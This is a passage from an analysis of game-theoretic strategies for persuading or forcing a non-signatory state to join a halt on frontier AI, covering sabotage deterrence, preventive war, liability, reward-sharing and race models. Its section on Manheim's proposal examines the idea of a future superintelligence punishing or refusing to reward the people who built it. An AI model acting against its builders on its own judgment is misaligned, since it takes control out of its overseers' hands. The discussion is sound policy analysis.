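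Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because attacking a large project is much easier than protecting it. An underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still reach the staff.

Whether the threat deters an outsider depends on the chance that the coalition will find the project, decide to attack, and succeed. Let M be that combined chance and F the outsider's payoff after a successful attack. Racing is then worth (1 − M)B + MF, so the outsider does at least as well by halting when

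M ≥ (B − J) / (B − F)

With B = 3, J = 2 and F = 0, M must be at least 33%. M is the product of three probabilities, so if they are equal, each must be at least about 69%. If an attack only delays the project, so that F is 1.5, M must be at least 67%, and each of the three must be at least about 87%.

The coalition is likely to find the project if it runs in a giant data centre, but much less likely if it runs efficient algorithms across several small sites. To deter anyone, the coalition must also make clear what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to agree on the stages of escalation so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war, but they count setting thresholds among the problems with no tidy technical solution.

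A halting coalition would have to set a lower threshold for acting than is needed to stop a state from seizing a monopoly on power, because a halt forbids all frontier development, including work that an outsider considers ordinary business. A numerical limit on training is easy to state, but the outsider may doubt that anyone would bomb a data centre over a model slightly better than last year's.

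That doubt could be reasonable. Suppose the coalition gets 0 if it stays exposed, 1 if it resumes racing, 3 if an attack restores the halt, and −10 if an attack starts a war. An attack with a 60% chance of restoring the halt, a 10% chance of starting a war, and a 30% chance of changing nothing is worth 0.8 on average. This is better than staying exposed but worse than resuming, so the coalition wouldn't attack. If the chance of war were 5% and the chance of success were still 60%, attacking would be worth 1.3 and the threat would be credible, but nobody can estimate the risk of war between nuclear powers that precisely.

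Secrecy also makes sabotage less effective as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which gives saboteurs cover. Sabotage will slow an outsider that blames bad luck for its failures, but it won't deter it. To be deterred, the outsider has to know that the coalition can sabotage its project, and telling it so helps it find and fix the vulnerability.

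Carlsmith sees one advantage in mutual sabotage: it could arise without a negotiated treaty. At a glance, though, he finds it "dangerously unstable", partly because it depends on states failing to develop good defences. The RAND analyst's doubts about conventional strikes and intelligence also apply here. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, but put more weight on cooperation.

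The proposal partly answers these doubts. Its first resort is cyberattack, which needs no missiles. It suggests a treaty, similar to the 1972 one that limited missile defences, in which states would agree not to fortify their data centres. It also suggests building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures are sensible, but most need cooperation from the state under threat, and an outsider that has refused to halt may refuse these too.

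They fit better inside an agreement. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States, China and others deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith likewise suggests that members might build their approved data centres where others could easily attack them if the agreement collapsed. A member that broke the agreement would then risk losing the computers it needed.

### When a threat leads to war

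Both *Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics assume that a state might attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The political scientist Robert Powell explained that such wars can happen even when both sides know a peaceful bargain would leave them better off, because the rising state can't credibly promise to keep the bargain once it is strong.

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The first state has a 70% chance of winning a war now, and war costs it 0.1 per period, so fighting now is worth 1.2 to it over the two periods. The rival's AI will cut the first state's chance of winning to 20% by the second period. Even if the rival gives up everything in the first period, it will concede only 0.1 in the second, because that is all the first state could then gain by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the first state, so it attacks.

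If AI reduced its chance only to 50%, peace could be worth up to 1.4 and the two could make a deal. War becomes likely when the coming shift in power is large compared with the losses from fighting. Superintelligence might cause a very large shift, which would make threats against an AI project more believable and the situation more dangerous.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added that states usually cause such shifts by choice, for instance by starting a weapons programme. If rivals can see the programme, the threat of attack deters it without a fight. The danger arises when a state might be hiding a programme, because it may hope to finish before anyone notices, and its rivals, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone.

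Even a low suspicion can be enough to justify a strike. If a strike lowers the coalition's payoff by 0.5 and prevents a loss of 3 whenever the project is real, striking raises its expected payoff once the chance that the project exists is above 17%. At that level of suspicion, five out of six attacks would hit a state that was building nothing. Monitoring that can clear an innocent outsider therefore benefits that outsider too, and this may be its best reason to let inspectors in without joining the halt.

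A large shift in power doesn't make war certain. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. But a state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent altogether would have more reason to attack than the United States had then.

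### Liability and shared prizes

Some responses change what an outsider gains by winning, without attacking it. In Tan's model, the size of a catastrophe doesn't deter a state from deploying an AI first, because the state would suffer the same loss if its rival deployed. Liability can restore the deterrent because only the state that deploys has to pay.

In the earlier example, deployment costs 1, the AI is safe with a probability of 85%, and a catastrophe costs each state 20. Without liability, a state deploys once the prize reaches 1.2. If it faced a fine of 20 for a catastrophe, it would wait until the prize reached 4.7, the same threshold as if it had no rival. If it had to pay the 20 to the other state as compensation, it would wait until the prize reached 8.2, the threshold that someone choosing for both states would set. Compensation works better than a fine because it also reduces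 the loss from coming second.

The fine may be impossible to collect after a global catastrophe, because there may be no court, or no developer with any assets left. A developer could pay a deposit beforehand, equal to the expected fine of 3 in this example, but only a government with power over the developer could require it. An outsider that has rejected the halt is unlikely to pay, although the coalition might seize assets that its companies hold abroad.

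Sharing the prize doesn't require a court to punish anyone. A 25% share for the loser, as in the mechanism described earlier, would double whatever the deployment threshold would otherwise be. It would raise the threshold from 1.2 to 2.4 on its own, and to 9.4 when combined with the fine of 20.

In both cases, the coalition has to decide whether to make its reward conditional on halting. A promise to share the benefits of AI whatever the outsider does reduces an outsider's fear of losing, but gives one that expects to win no reason to stop. A reward given only while the outsider halts raises J. An outsider with B = 3 and J = 2 would need a reward worth more than 1, and an outsider in deadlock would need more than that if it also feared exposure. If the reward came in instalments, an outsider that broke out later would lose the remaining ones.

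### Rewarding the safe and punishing the unsafe

The Anh Han and colleagues have compared rewards and punishments in evolutionary models of an AI race. Developers in these models tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate an equilibrium, so a practice spreads if the developers who adopt it do better than the others.

In a simple version, pairs of developers race for a prize, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast but may lose everything in an accident. An unsafe developer beats a safe one, while two of the same kind share the prize. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives 1.5 times as often, so developers as a group do better by being safe only when the risk of an accident is above 33%. But safe behaviour tends to spread only when the risk is above 78%, because a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers who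 copy each other tend to become unsafe, although they would all do better if everyone were safe.

Punishment can close that gap. If a safe developer gives up 0.2 of its own speed to slow an unsafe opponent by 0.8, the unsafe developer works at 0.7 and the safe one at 0.8, so the safe one wins and its behaviour spreads. This happens even when the risk is below 33% and developers would have done better to go fast. Han and colleagues warn about this kind of over-regulation.

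Han and colleagues conclude that rewards can encourage safety without the loss of innovation that punishment may cause. If two safe developers helped each other enough to double their speed, safety would spread once the risk was above 56% instead of 78%, and everyone would reach the prize sooner.

That advantage disappears for a coalition that wants a halt, because it is trying to prevent faster development. It would have to offer something else, such as trade or access to existing AI. The worry about over-regulation also matters less, since an accident in these models ruins only the developer that caused it. If an accident could also ruin everyone else, the group would want caution at a risk well below 33%.

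### Letting the future AI enforce the agreement

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, David Manheim (2026) proposes a penalty that no government would have to impose. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, companies and states would publicly agree that whoever breaks an agreement on AI should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence with broadly human values would understand treachery and would know about this public agreement, probably from its training data. It might then punish the people who had built it by cheating, or refuse to reward them.

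Suppose a state values a joint halt at 0.5, a safe win at 1, and a catastrophe at −1. If the AI has an 85% chance of being safe, breaking the halt has an expected value of 0.70, so the state would break it. But the state would do better to halt if it thought there was at least a 24% chance that a safe superintelligence would leave a state that broke the halt with nothing. This penalty applies only if the AI is safe, which is the only case in which the state could gain from breaking the halt.

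Manheim accepts that the AI might not care about the agreement, either because it has no concern for human values or because it obeys its builders and ignores promises made to anyone else. He thinks that building an AI that obeys only its builders would be disastrous for them too, because nobody could trust it. A government might disagree and want an AI that obeys it against all others. If the government succeeded in training one, the threatened penalty would disappear.

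Manheim's proposal also fits a state that signs and then builds in secret better than an outsider that openly refused to sign, because the outsider has broken no promise and deceived nobody. A superintelligence might still punish the outsider for ignoring a widely endorsed rule, but only if it treats the rule as binding on those who rejected it. Manheim claims only that wide acceptance would shift incentives at least slightly, which seems about right.

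### Reaching an outsider that never signed

These responses differ in how much they depend on the outsider's consent and on whether the coalition knows the outsider exists.

| Response | Open outsider that would accept a joint halt | Open outsider in deadlock | Hidden outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt and resume | Can persuade it, if the trial costs the coalition little | No effect | No effect until discovery |
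| Reward for halting | Works if large enough and believable | Needs a larger reward | It may take the reward and keep building |
| Liability | Only through assets or companies within reach | The same | No effect until discovery |
| Penalty imposed by a future AI | Weak, since it broke no promise | Weak | Weak |
| Chip controls and better security | Slow it down | Slow it down | Slow it down if they cut off its sources |
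| Sabotage | May deter or delay it | May deter or delay it | May delay it after discovery |

Liability and penalties agreed in advance work mainly on members, which have accepted the rules and have something to lose under them. Trade clubs can influence a non-member only through what it buys and sells. Against an open outsider that sees the danger, a trial halt combined with a reward looks better than a threat of force, because the coalition loses less if it fails and doesn't risk a war.

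That combination would not get a determined outsider in deadlock to stop unless the reward were enormous. Otherwise, the coalition can only slow the outsider's work, and the effects fade. An attack that sets a project back by a year has to be repeated the next year, against people who have learned from it. If each attack had an 80% chance of success, the chance of five in a row succeeding would be only 33%.
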